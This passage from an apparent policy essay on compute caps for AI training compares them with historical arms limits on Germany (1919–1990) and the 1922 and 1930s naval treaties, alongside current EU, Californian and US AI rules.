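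The administration completed its voluntary framework for testing models in August but had still not released it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Outsiders therefore can't tell what developers are asked to do under it or what happens to one that declines. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that individual decisions like the one on Mythos can accumulate until they have the effect of a rule that nobody has debated. The public record so far shows that the government can block particular models and has done so once.

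The episode also shows how much official discretion can matter. The first letter applied to one company, and the second made members of the public wait unless they were on a list. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model and refusing the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but voters would have trouble finding out under a secret framework.

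Stigler's theory explains the episode less well. The government stopped a leading company, and Michael Aaron Cody (2026) notes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Amazon was among those who warned about Anthropic's safeguards, and it develops its own models but is also a large investor in Anthropic. A company that wanted to use licensing against its rivals could learn from the case that a well-placed warning works, but there is little sign that anyone used a warning that way here.

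### Are the thresholds written around a handful of firms?

When EU negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in December 2023, public estimates put only a couple of models above it. Within two years more than 30 had passed it, including, by Epoch AI's estimate, one from Mistral. A critic could reasonably have said at first that the threshold singled out OpenAI and Google. The increase supports the usual reply, which is that drafters chose compute because it tracks capability, and that a fixed number covers more developers as chips get cheaper.

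A threshold that covers hundreds of models will include many that are no longer near the frontier, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the EU figure to 10²⁶. The Commission can amend the figure, but no formula requires it to keep up with larger training runs. Kumar and Manning also examine a moving threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. They expect it to cover about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. This would keep the focus on the most powerful models, but the law would always apply mainly to the leading developers and those close behind them.

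The reply about capability does not help California's and New York's revenue test, because $500 million in sales does not measure what a model can do. The test's defenders have to rely on ability to pay, which is a sound reason to excuse a company from expensive paperwork but a poor reason to let it train a model that others may not. A treaty that copied the revenue test into a compute cap would therefore be much harder to defend than SB 53.

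### Do the exemptions leave the same danger unregulated?

A model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. He said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models.

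SB 53 gives companies below its revenue threshold fewer duties, but they must still publish a report on their models and tell the state about serious incidents. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up below the threshold that hid an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under SB 53 itself.

The objection is weaker against the EU's treatment of open models, since the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. But nobody can recall an open model, so a fine or correction order cannot undo its release. A requirement to test the model beforehand is therefore more useful than any power to act later, and in China it is uncertain whether publishing a model triggers such a requirement at all.

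None of the four laws clearly covers a model that a defence ministry trains for itself. Governments say they control their armed forces by other means. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, for instance, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it sets no limit on the size of a training run. Each government may trust its own internal orders, but a rival cannot read all of them or check that soldiers follow them. If negotiators copied the EU's military exclusion into an international cap, any state could exceed the cap by having its army train the model.

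## How did limits aimed at Germany fare between 1919 and 1990?

An exemption for armies would at least be open to every army. Some arms limits have applied to a single state, which for much of the twentieth century was Germany. The victors of the First World War restricted Germany by name in 1919. In 1952 its neighbours tried to restrict it through a rule that named no country, and when that failed, West Germany restricted itself. In 1990 the two German governments offered a ceiling on their combined forces as part of the settlement that let them unite.

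### The Versailles limits

Part V of the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, abolished conscription and had an Inter-Allied commission monitor compliance, according to the summary in German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty* (1919). It also banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. The navy could keep six battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats in commission, with 15,000 personnel. Germany could not replace a battleship for 20 years, and the new ship could not exceed 10,000 tons. The naval figures come from *Naval clauses*, the annotated text from the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

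*From Versailles to Baghdad* (2023), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists conscription, supervision and general disarmament as the Allies' main disagreements. Britain wanted to end conscription in Germany, but the French marshal Ferdinand Foch feared that a small professional army would later supply the officers for a much larger one. The Allies settled the matter by making the professional army even smaller. The German parliament accepted the Treaty of Versailles under threat of invasion, while the Allied blockade continued. The modern rule that voids treaties obtained by force did not yet exist.

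In Part V, as given in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Versailles Treaty* (1919), Germany accepts its limits to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". German governments read this as a bargain in which the others would disarm too. The victors could reply that the sentence stated a purpose but gave them no duty. It set no date or figures for the general limitation, and no remedy if it never came. As early as March 1919, Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, thought permanent limits on Germany would be futile unless the victors also limited themselves.

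The Allies were slow to limit their own arms. The leading naval powers accepted ratios for their battleships at Washington in 1922, but limits on land armies were harder to agree on. The League of Nations set up a preparatory commission in 1925, which finished a draft convention in December 1930. The disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, when Germany had been under its own limits for twelve years.

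### Equality of rights at Geneva

Germany told the conference that the other states should either disarm to its level or let it rearm to theirs. In the terms used for compute caps, Germany was claiming equality of rule. France argued for something closer to equality of effect. Germany had about 65 million people to France's 41 million, and more heavy industry, so equal limits on both armies would leave Germany the stronger power if the limits ever broke down. Both arguments were serious, and no single troop figure could satisfy both.

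Germany stopped attending the Geneva disarmament conference in the summer of 1932. To bring it back, Britain, France, Italy and the United States joined it in a declaration on 11 December that accepted equality of rights for Germany as a guiding principle, within a system that would provide security for all nations. This gave Germany and France the wording each wanted, but the five governments left the arms limits for later. The German delegation was already sceptical, seven weeks before Hitler became chancellor. A dispatch of 12 December in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, reports that Germany would withdraw again if it found the methods for putting the declaration into practice unsatisfactory.

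The next dispute was over when other countries would disarm. In early May 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt told Hjalmar Schacht, the head of Germany's central bank, that the United States would insist on Germany staying at its existing level of armament. He said he would support efforts to bring everyone else's offensive weapons down to that level, according to a State Department history on the online archive ibiblio. Germany would eventually have had equality, but until then it would have had to trust the others to reduce. On 14 October John Simon, the British foreign secretary, presented a plan with the same weakness. Germany could acquire no new kinds of weapon for about four years, while inspectors supervised all the armies, and the heavily armed states would cut their weapons only after that. Germany left the conference that day and announced that it would leave the League too.

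### Open rearmament and the 35 per cent fleet

In March 1935 Germany reintroduced conscription and openly began building an air force. Hitler announced an army of 36 divisions, several times what Versailles allowed, and blamed the other powers for failing to disarm. Britain, France and Italy condemned the step at a meeting in Stresa in April, but did nothing to reverse it.

Two months later, in an exchange of notes on 18 June 1935, Britain separately agreed with Germany that the German fleet could reach 35 per cent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies, category by category. The limit for submarines was 45 per cent, and Germany could exceed it after giving notice and discussing the matter with Britain. The British government hoped to prevent a naval race and keep its supremacy, according to German History in Documents and Images. The deal cancelled the Versailles naval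 articles only between Britain and Germany, according to the State Department's notes in the Office of the Historian. The articles technically remained in force for everyone else, so Britain had approved a fleet that still broke Germany's obligations to France.

This limit was also unequal, but Germany had agreed to it without a threat of invasion. It also barely constrained Germany at first, because German shipyards needed years to build that many ships. Germany was still well short of 35 per cent in battleships when Hitler renounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, less than four years after it was made. The World War II Database's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* blames a British policy of "encirclement"; Britain had recently guaranteed Poland's independence. In the World War II Database's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying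 to the German Memorandum*, Britain replied that the agreement was permanent and that neither side could end it alone.

### How much did unequal treatment matter?

Unfairness helped undermine the Versailles limits, though it may not fully explain why they failed. The German grievance was genuine and older than Hitler's government. Earlier German governments had pressed the same claim, and the threat to leave Geneva again also predates him. The unfairness also weakened the people who might have enforced the limits. By 1935 many in Britain thought that Germany was only taking back what any other state had, and few wanted to risk a war to keep its army at 100,000 men.

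But grievance over unequal limits does not fully explain German rearmament. The other powers accepted equality in principle before Hitler took office, and he then went far past it. In February 1933 he told his generals in private that he wanted to rearm and conquer living space in the east. An equal ceiling for France and Germany would also have obstructed those plans.

Germany had also begun evading the limits long before. Its pilots trained secretly at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from the mid-1920s. The Allied inspectors left in January 1927, and no one replaced them. In 1928 Germany laid down the first of its "pocket battleships", which were nominally within the 10,000-ton limit. Its designers saved weight, partly by welding the hull, to fit armour and guns that gave it striking power comparable to a battleship's. Better training methods would weaken a compute cap in the same way.

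So the inequality of the limits best explains why German governments of every kind contested them and why other governments lost the will to enforce them, but it does not explain why Germany armed for conquest. A general treaty with equal limits would probably not have stopped Hitler, though he would have had a much weaker excuse for breaking it, and his neighbours would have had fewer doubts about responding.

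### A European army that named nobody

After 1945 the Allies disarmed Germany completely. The Korean War led the United States to seek West German soldiers to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union, and NATO's council took up the question in September 1950. France, which Germany had invaded ten years earlier, did not want a new German army. In October its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed putting German soldiers into a European army under common political institutions. Under the original Pleven Plan, every member except West Germany would have kept national forces outside the European army.

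The negotiators soon dropped that version. When the Belgian government explained the treaty to parliament in the Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi portant approbation des Actes internationaux* (1953), it described how a limited experiment in pooling forces had grown into a full defence community. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the European Defence Community treaty on 27 May 1952. Article 6, in the translation in the U.S. Senate's *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952), rules out "any discrimination among the member States".

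Two of the treaty's general rules nevertheless affected West Germany differently. Article 9 forbade every member to keep national armed forces, but Article 10 made exceptions, chiefly for defending territories outside Europe. France, Belgium and the Netherlands had such territories, but West Germany did not.

The second rule, Article 107, controlled weapons. It worked in stages:

- No one could produce, import or export the war materiel on a long list, or build prototypes of it, without a licence. The list ran from rifles to warships and atomic weapons.
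- A nine-member executive called the Commissariat granted the licences, and no country could have more than two of its nine members.
- For the most dangerous items, set out in a second annex, the Commissariat could grant no licence in "strategically exposed areas" unless the Council of Ministers agreed unanimously.

Any member government could block production in an exposed area through its minister on the Council. The article does not name a country. In a later paper, held in the National Security Archive, the British government inferred that the phrase was meant for West Germany and explained that the drafters could not say so openly because of Article 6. The second annex covered atomic, biological and chemical weapons, missiles, influence mines (naval mines that a passing ship sets off without touching them), larger warships and military aircraft.

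In February 1952 the American, British and French foreign ministers privately agreed with Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, on the text of a letter he would send. According to the Office of the Historian's *Paper Agreed Upon by Secretary of State Acheson, Foreign Secretary Eden* (1952), Adenauer would state that West Germany was in a strategically exposed position and would not regard the refusal of licences to make certain weapons as discrimination, on condition that German units received the weapons they needed, from whatever source, on terms no worse than those of other members. He would also prevent military research on these weapons unless the community asked for it. West Germany would therefore give up making certain arms but could still use some of them.

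The wording was partly a disguise, but it also reflected a real risk. West Germany bordered the Soviet bloc, and a Soviet attack might quickly have captured a missile factory there. The members could have shown they believed in the principle by applying it to exposed parts of their own countries, but none was willing to when the question came up again in 1954.

The treaty never took effect. West Germany and the three Benelux countries ratified it, but France and Italy did not, according to ALCIDE (2025), a group of scholars and policymakers who want to revive it. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to drop the matter without debating the treaty itself. Some deputies objected to there being any German soldiers, and others to the loss of a French army or to Britain's absence. The vote doesn't show how much each objection mattered. But to restrict West Germany without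 naming it, France had also accepted limits on itself. It had agreed to merge most of its own forces in Europe and to ask a European body for permission to build an atomic bomb.

### West Germany restricts itself

Within five weeks of the French vote, the six met Britain, the United States and Canada in London to find a replacement. The British paper in the National Security Archive lists wishes that the nine governments could not reconcile. West Germany wanted no discriminatory provisions. All the others wanted to bar it from making certain weapons, including atomic, biological and chemical ones. France wanted complete freedom to make any weapon itself. The Benelux countries were ready to give up atomic, biological and chemical weapons, but wanted to keep making others, such as tanks, that they hoped to deny to West Germany.

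The negotiators could not reuse the idea of exposed areas, since no other country would accept it for any part of its own territory. Adenauer ended the deadlock by declaring that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons. He said that he was doing so voluntarily and not because of any exposed area. The British paper describes this as "explicitly accepting de facto discrimination".

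The governments put his declaration into a protocol signed in Paris on 23 October 1954. The other members "take note of and record their agreement with" the declaration rather than imposing the limits themselves (German History in Documents and Images, *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty*, 1954). The declaration banned West Germany from making atomic, biological and chemical weapons, and included no procedure for lifting that ban. A second list covered long-range and guided missiles, influence mines, strategic bombers, warships above 3,000 tons and submarines above 350 tons. West Germany could ask for changes to this list, but they needed a recommendation from NATO's supreme commander and a two-thirds vote of the members.

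West Germany gained a good deal in exchange. It joined NATO in May 1955 and the occupation ended, although the three Western powers kept some rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole. The members of the Brussels Treaty, a 1948 defence pact between Britain, France and the Benelux countries, admitted West Germany and Italy and renamed their organisation Western European Union. The Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954) replaced a reference in the preamble to "renewal by Germany of a policy of aggression" with a clause about promoting the unity of Europe.

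The others also accepted some limits. Each member's contribution to NATO on the continent had a maximum, which the members could raise only by unanimous vote. West Germany's maximum was twelve divisions and 1,350 aircraft, the figures from the failed treaty. Britain also promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent.

### Which members escaped the controls?

The Western European Union's new arms control agency had to verify West Germany's promises and check weapon stocks in the other continental states. Britain escaped most of this because the controls applied only on the mainland of Europe, a geographical phrase that again singled out a country without naming it. The controls covered British forces in Germany but not factories and bases in Britain.

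France was on the mainland, so its position was formally weaker. Once a member that had kept the right to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons began "effective production" on the mainland, the Council was to limit its stocks by majority vote. That control never started. In December 1959 Vice-Admiral John Hughes Hallett, who followed the subject for the organisation's assembly, complained in the House of Commons that the agency still had no staff to inspect nuclear weapons. He had heard that the Council could not reach unanimity, although he thought a majority should have been enough. France tested its first bomb two months later, in the Algerian Sahara, and the Council never set a limit on its stocks.

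The debate in Hansard (1959), the official record of the British Parliament, describes other gaps. Inspectors could enter a factory only if the government and the firm agreed, because no member had yet ratified the convention allowing unannounced visits. Hughes Hallett had also heard that some allies resented Britain's exemption. He doubted that it mattered much but suggested that Britain might consider submitting voluntarily to encourage the others to cooperate.

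In West Germany's own promise, Adenauer had renounced making these weapons only "in its territory". Read literally, that allowed West Germany to make them abroad or buy them. According to the British paper, the phrase came from the earlier talk of exposed areas, and probably no one in London saw it as a loophole. NATO and the Western European Union also had some control over the arms that German forces held. Still, in 1957 and 1958 French, Italian and West German ministers discussed developing nuclear weapons together, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France and ended the talks.

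Despite these gaps, West Germany kept its central promise. It never built a nuclear weapon, and it later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen* (Geppert and Löttel, 2025) describes a European consensus on the German nuclear question that formed around 1960 and survived the upheaval of 1989 and 1990. The members relaxed the second list step by step, however, and removed its last restrictions in 1984, by which time West Germany was an established ally.

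### The 370,000-troop ceiling of 1990

When East and West Germany prepared to unite in 1990, they had well over half a million troops between them, and several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers were still in the East. Moscow wanted a limit on the new German army before it would withdraw its soldiers. Chancellor Helmut Kohl accepted a limit but did not want Germany to be the only country under one.

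The solution was for West Germany to make the promise at a separate set of talks. In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Vienna. On 30 August the West German government told the other participants that a united Germany would reduce its forces to 370,000 within three to four years, with no more than 345,000 in the army and air force. The reduction would begin when the first CFE agreement took effect. The government also said it assumed that the other participants would make their own contributions in later negotiations, "including measures to limit personnel strengths".

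Two weeks later the two German states and the four wartime Allies copied the statement into their peace settlement, which Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (1991). The four Allies only "take note" of the statement. They also give up their remaining rights in Germany and recognise its full sovereignty, including its right to choose its alliances. Article 4 links the Soviet withdrawal, due by the end of 1994, to the German reduction. Germany also reaffirmed its renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, this time covering possession and control as well as manufacture, which closed the gap left by "in its territory".

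The assumption about other states resembles the promise in the preamble of 1919, but this time the others followed within two years. The OSCE's *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces* (1992), which 29 states adopted on 10 July, lists national limits. Germany's is 345,000, the figure it had already given for its army and air force. France has 325,000, Italy 315,000, Britain 260,000 and Russia 1,450,000. The United States may keep 250,000 troops in the area. Because the other states were limited too, Germany could hardly complain of being singled out. Its ceiling was only 6 per cent higher than France's, although its population was about 40 per cent larger, so France could hardly complain that Germany was free to dominate.

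These limits were fairly soft. States largely chose their own figures, and the agreement bound them politically but not legally. It left out most naval personnel and internal security forces, and it counted only troops between the Atlantic and the Urals. A state could lower its limit by giving notice. To raise it, the state had to explain its reasons and wait 42 days, and any objection could lead to a special conference. Germany's promise to keep no more than 370,000 troops was in a formal treaty with no procedure for revision, so its position never quite matched its neighbours'.

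### What made the limits acceptable?

The table compares the five arrangements, including the British naval deal.

| Limit on Germany | What others accepted | What Germany gained | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919 | A general limit at some later date | Peace and an end to the blockade | About 15 years on paper, with secret breaches |
| Naval agreement, 1935 | No new limit | Release from the Versailles naval limits, as far as Britain was concerned | Under 4 years |
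| Defence community, 1952 | A common army and arms licences | An army and a formally equal place | Never took effect |
| Declaration of 1954 | Force ceilings and partial inspection | NATO membership and most of its sovereignty | Ban on atomic, biological and chemical arms still in force; the rest ended by 1984 |
| Troop ceiling, 1990 | Equipment limits in 1990 and troop ceilings in 1992 | Unity, full sovereignty and Soviet withdrawal | Still in force |

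Whether a limit applied equally to every country does not predict whether it lasted. The 1952 treaty came closest to formal equality but never took effect, while the 1954 declaration was openly one-sided and its core has lasted more than 70 years. Consent is a better predictor, but it isn't sufficient, since Hitler consented to the naval agreement and dropped it when it no longer suited him.

The two limits that lasted came with benefits that Germany would have risked by breaking them. West Germany relied on NATO for its defence, and above all on American nuclear weapons, so a secret bomb programme could have left it less secure. In 1919 the Allies had offered little beyond an end to hostilities, and once Germany had that, they could not easily take it back. The form of the promise also seems to have helped, because Adenauer and Kohl could each present the limit at home as their country's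 own decision, which no German politician could do with Versailles.

Other explanations are possible. West Germany was a stable democracy that hosted hundreds of thousands of allied troops, and most of its voters did not want nuclear weapons. A differently worded limit might have held just as well. All these cases also concern one country, which lost two world wars. It is hard to imagine the United States or China being in a similarly weak position and accepting a one-sided limit on AI training.

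Germany has also found the 1990 ceiling of 370,000 troops easy to keep. After the Cold War it cut its forces to roughly half that number by the mid-2020s, and its current expansion plans would still leave it well under the limit. Russia suspended its part in the reciprocal arrangement, the CFE treaty, in 2007 and left in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended theirs, but Germany had no practical reason to demand release from its own promise. By contrast, training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a cap set at twice the size of a developer's largest run would start to hold that developer back in about five months.

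## Did naval limits by fixed ratio last?

The largest navies had already limited themselves by ratio when Britain and Germany agreed in 1935 to cap the German fleet at 35 per cent of the British. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy fixed the size of their battle fleets in proportion to one another. Unlike the limits on Germany, this treaty bound the strongest states of the day, none of which had just defeated the others. The ratios held until the end of 1936, when the treaty expired because Japan refused to continue it.

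### Unequal fleets, equal ships

The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets openly unequal limits on each country's fleet of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), but the same limits on every new ship. Article IV caps total tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Under Articles V and VI, no capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre. Japan could therefore build a ship as powerful as any new American one, but could have only about three such ships for every five American ships.

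The totals were targets for the future. At the start, each country kept a set of named ships, totaling 580,450 tons for Britain, 500,650 for the United States and 301,320 for Japan. Britain's set included the *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was well over the new maximum for a single ship. With a few exceptions, no country could begin building a new capital ship for ten years, and after that only to replace one that was 20 years old.

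The treaty measured ships by "standard displacement", which left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers, so a navy that had to cross oceans did not use up its allowance on fuel. The treaty created no inspectors, and each government sent the others the dates and dimensions of its new ships.

### What Japan got for a smaller fleet

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 by listing the ships he wanted each navy to scrap. Japan's naval planners wanted at least 70 per cent of American strength, but the Americans insisted on 60, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts. The difference mattered because Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defending one, according to *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh,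 2025). If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, too small to attack by that standard. At 60 per cent, it would be 1.67 times the size, which was enough.

Japan's navy minister, Tomosaburo Kato, accepted a 60 per cent ratio in exchange for a freeze on fortifications. Under Article XIX, the United States could not build or strengthen bases in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, and Britain could not do so in Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same freeze on Formosa and several island chains. Hawaii was exempt, as was Singapore, which lies just west of the meridian bounding the British zone. An American fleet would therefore have to cross the western Pacific without a strong base at the other end. Japanese planners thought an attacker needed a fleet half again as large as the defender's, and the American fleet would fall below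 that margin if it lost more than a tenth of its strength on the way.

Kato had other reasons to settle. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that he saw the treaty would shrink the American fleet too. Japan was struggling to pay for its own shipbuilding programme, and he believed that only the United States could lend it money. The Americans also knew roughly what he would accept. An article in the U.S. Naval Institute's history magazine says their code-breakers were reading Japanese cables, which confirmed press reports about the terms Tokyo needed.

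The last obstacle was one battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as unfinished, but the Japanese insisted that it was complete and refused to give it up. It carried 16-inch guns, which very few ships then had, so keeping it would have upset the balance among the newest ships. In the compromise described by Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship. The United States completed two battleships that were over 90 per cent finished, and Britain, which had none under construction, could build two new ones. Both gave up older ships in return.

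Hughes had first proposed totals of 500,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. The final totals were 5 per cent higher for all three. The ratio survived only because an exception for one Japanese ship led to exceptions for four American and British ships. Negotiators who exempt one nearly finished training run from a compute cap might face demands for further exemptions.

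### Competition moves to cruisers

The treaty defined a capital ship as one above 10,000 tons or with guns above 8 inches. It set totals for aircraft carriers in the same 5:5:3 ratio, but did not limit how many other smaller warships a country could have. Navies soon began building cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count towards the carrier totals, and in 1929 Japan began building the *Ryujo*, which its designers meant to keep under that threshold.

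A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers. President Calvin Coolidge wanted to extend the battleship ratio to them, while Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers and Japan wanted a better ratio than 60 per cent. The worst quarrel was between Britain and the United States, which had equal battle fleets. Christopher Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis, places the low point of Anglo-American relations just after this conference.

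The three governments agreed on new ceilings in London in April 1930, but France and Italy did not accept them. The table combines the 1922 ceilings with those in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a copy of the London text on a naval reference site.

| Type of ship | United States (tons) | British Empire (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the US |
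|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Across the four types limited in 1930, Japan had 69.75 per cent of the American total, almost exactly what its navy had demanded. But it had only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought decisive. The United States softened this by promising to build slowly. It planned to have 15 of its 18 heavy cruisers by 1935 and to complete the other three no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938. When the treaty ran out at the end of 1936, Japan would still have had about 68 per cent of the American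 total in heavy cruisers, though its admirals could see that the ratio would fall to 60 per cent once the last American ships were finished.

The London treaty also closed the loophole for small carriers and removed nine more capital ships from service. That left 15 each for the United States and Britain and 9 for Japan, exactly 5:5:3. Japan could keep one of the ships removed from service, the *Hiyei*, for training if it removed most of the armour and some of the guns. Japan rearmed the ship after the treaties lapsed.

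### The common upper limit

By 1934 Japan wanted to replace the ratios with a "common upper limit", a single total that no navy could exceed. Larger navies would have to scrap ships to reach it, and smaller ones could build up to it. Papers Past's *Japan to Act* reports that the Japanese ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, said Japan would discard half its navy if the others accepted the idea. The equivalent for compute caps is a common ceiling, which helps whoever is behind.

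Norman Davis gave the American answer on 15 January 1936 in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*: "Equal armaments do not insure equal security." A country's safety also depended on its distance from rivals, the length of its coasts and the territories it had to defend. The United States had to cover two oceans and Britain an empire, while Japan could keep its fleet close to home. Davis argued that equal totals would give Japan far more than it needed for defence. He proposed instead that everyone reduce by the same proportion, which would have left the American lead intact.

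Davis was right that equal fleets would have made Japan much stronger in its own region. But his claim that the existing ratios already gave everyone nearly equal security suited the country with the largest allowance, and there was no neutral measure of security to test it against. Japan recognised that countries had different needs and offered small adjustments within the common limit, but it would not accept an equal right to build if it had to promise not to use it. Oh quotes Tsuneo Matsudaira, its ambassador in London, calling this "a disguised continuance of the ratio system". Adenauer later accepted much the same arrangement for West Germany by presenting a lower limit as his country's own choice.

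Japan had already given notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The treaty ran until 31 December 1936, and any party could end it then by giving two years' notice, so Japan acted two days before the deadline. Under Article XXIII, one country's notice ended the treaty for all five. Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan had asked the others to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934) accepted in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that Japan had the right to leave. The Japanese delegation walked out of the second London conference on the day Davis gave his answer.

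### Escalator clauses

A limit among members can leave them exposed if an outsider keeps building. The London treaty of 1930 addressed this in Article 21, later called the escalator clause. If a member decided that an outsider's new warships threatened its security, it could raise its own tonnage after telling the other members how much it needed and why, and they could then raise theirs in proportion. The clause mainly protected Britain, which worried about French and Italian building. It preserved the ratios, but each member judged for itself whether it faced a threat. The U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* (1936) lists correspondence from the treaty's last months about keeping extra ships under Article 21 and a related clause.

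After Japan walked out, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936 that dropped the ratios, so a country could build as many battleships as it wanted. According to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, capital ships still could not exceed 35,000 tons, and members had to announce their building plans at least four months before starting a ship. The treaty also lowered the maximum gun calibre to 14 inches, but only if all five Washington powers agreed to it by April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit went back up to 16 inches.

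The escalator clause in this treaty, Article 25, worked in steps:

- An outsider authorised, built or bought a ship that broke the limits on size or guns.
- A member that wanted to respond told the others how far it would depart from the limits, and why.
- The members consulted for three months and tried to keep the departures small.
- After that, each could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required, unless they had agreed otherwise.

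By February 1938, members of the British Parliament were asking about reports that Japan was planning 43,000-ton ships (Hansard, 1938). Britain and its partners asked Japan to assure them it would stay within the limits, but Japan refused. Britain cited both the reports and the refusal when it invoked the clause, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. On 30 June the three members raised the maximum to 45,000 tons. Britain had wanted a lower figure and would stay at 40,000 for the time being, according to Hansard's report of that day's debate. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain, and Italy accepted the new limit in December.

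The clause kept the treaty in force for another year, until Britain suspended the treaty on the day it declared war on Germany. But the members had badly underestimated Japan, which was outside the treaty. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of well over 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. A compute cap with an escalator would have the same weakness if its members had to guess the size of a secret training run.

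An AI agreement would also have to work faster than the naval treaties did. Finke suggests letting parties leave on four months' notice, because the quickest frontier data centre took about that long to build. Battleships took years, so the naval powers could give two years' notice and spend three months consulting.

### Ships scrapped and money saved

The immediate results were large. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a slide deck from a publisher of naval wargames, puts the capital ships due for scrapping at more than 1.6 million tons, a rough figure that includes unfinished ships. Oh reports that arms fell from 47.8 per cent of Japanese government spending in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930. The treaties did not cause all of that decline, but a battleship race would have made it much harder.

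According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, historians now generally agree that the treaties reduced spending and improved relations but did not end competition among naval officers. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) credits the conference with averting a race in very large battleships, but blames the treaties for slowing British and American rearmament in the 1930s. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) is more sceptical, arguing that the treaty followed cuts that all three governments already favoured. Britain, for instance, had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume in their planning that there would be no major war for ten years. This is a fair objection to crediting the treaty with the whole reduction in shipbuilding. Still, a government that wants to cut its fleet may hesitate if its rival might not do the same, and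 the treaty removed that worry.

Limits on battleships also shifted effort to other kinds of warships. Article IX let each country turn two of the ships it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the capital ships *Akagi* and *Kaga* under this rule, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Why did the ratios end?

One explanation for Japan's hostility to the ratio is resentment. In November 1934 Matsudaira told Davis that the hostility came from the American Immigration Act of 1924, which barred immigrants from Japan and, in Japanese eyes, branded the Japanese an inferior race. President Roosevelt dismissed this as a smokescreen. The political scientist Steven Ward takes the grievance more seriously. He argues that a rising state turns against the existing order when it comes to believe others will never accept it as an equal.

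Oh objects that the timing is wrong. Japan had suffered a similar humiliation in 1919, when the other powers rejected its proposal for a racial equality clause in the League of Nations covenant. It still signed the Washington treaty, and then the London treaty in 1930, six years after the Immigration Act. In 1928 most of Japan's naval leaders still thought the treaties had benefited their country, and crowds in Tokyo cheered the delegates when they returned from London. Japan's leaders had presented the lower ratio as a condition of joining the great powers, and most of the elite had accepted it on those terms.

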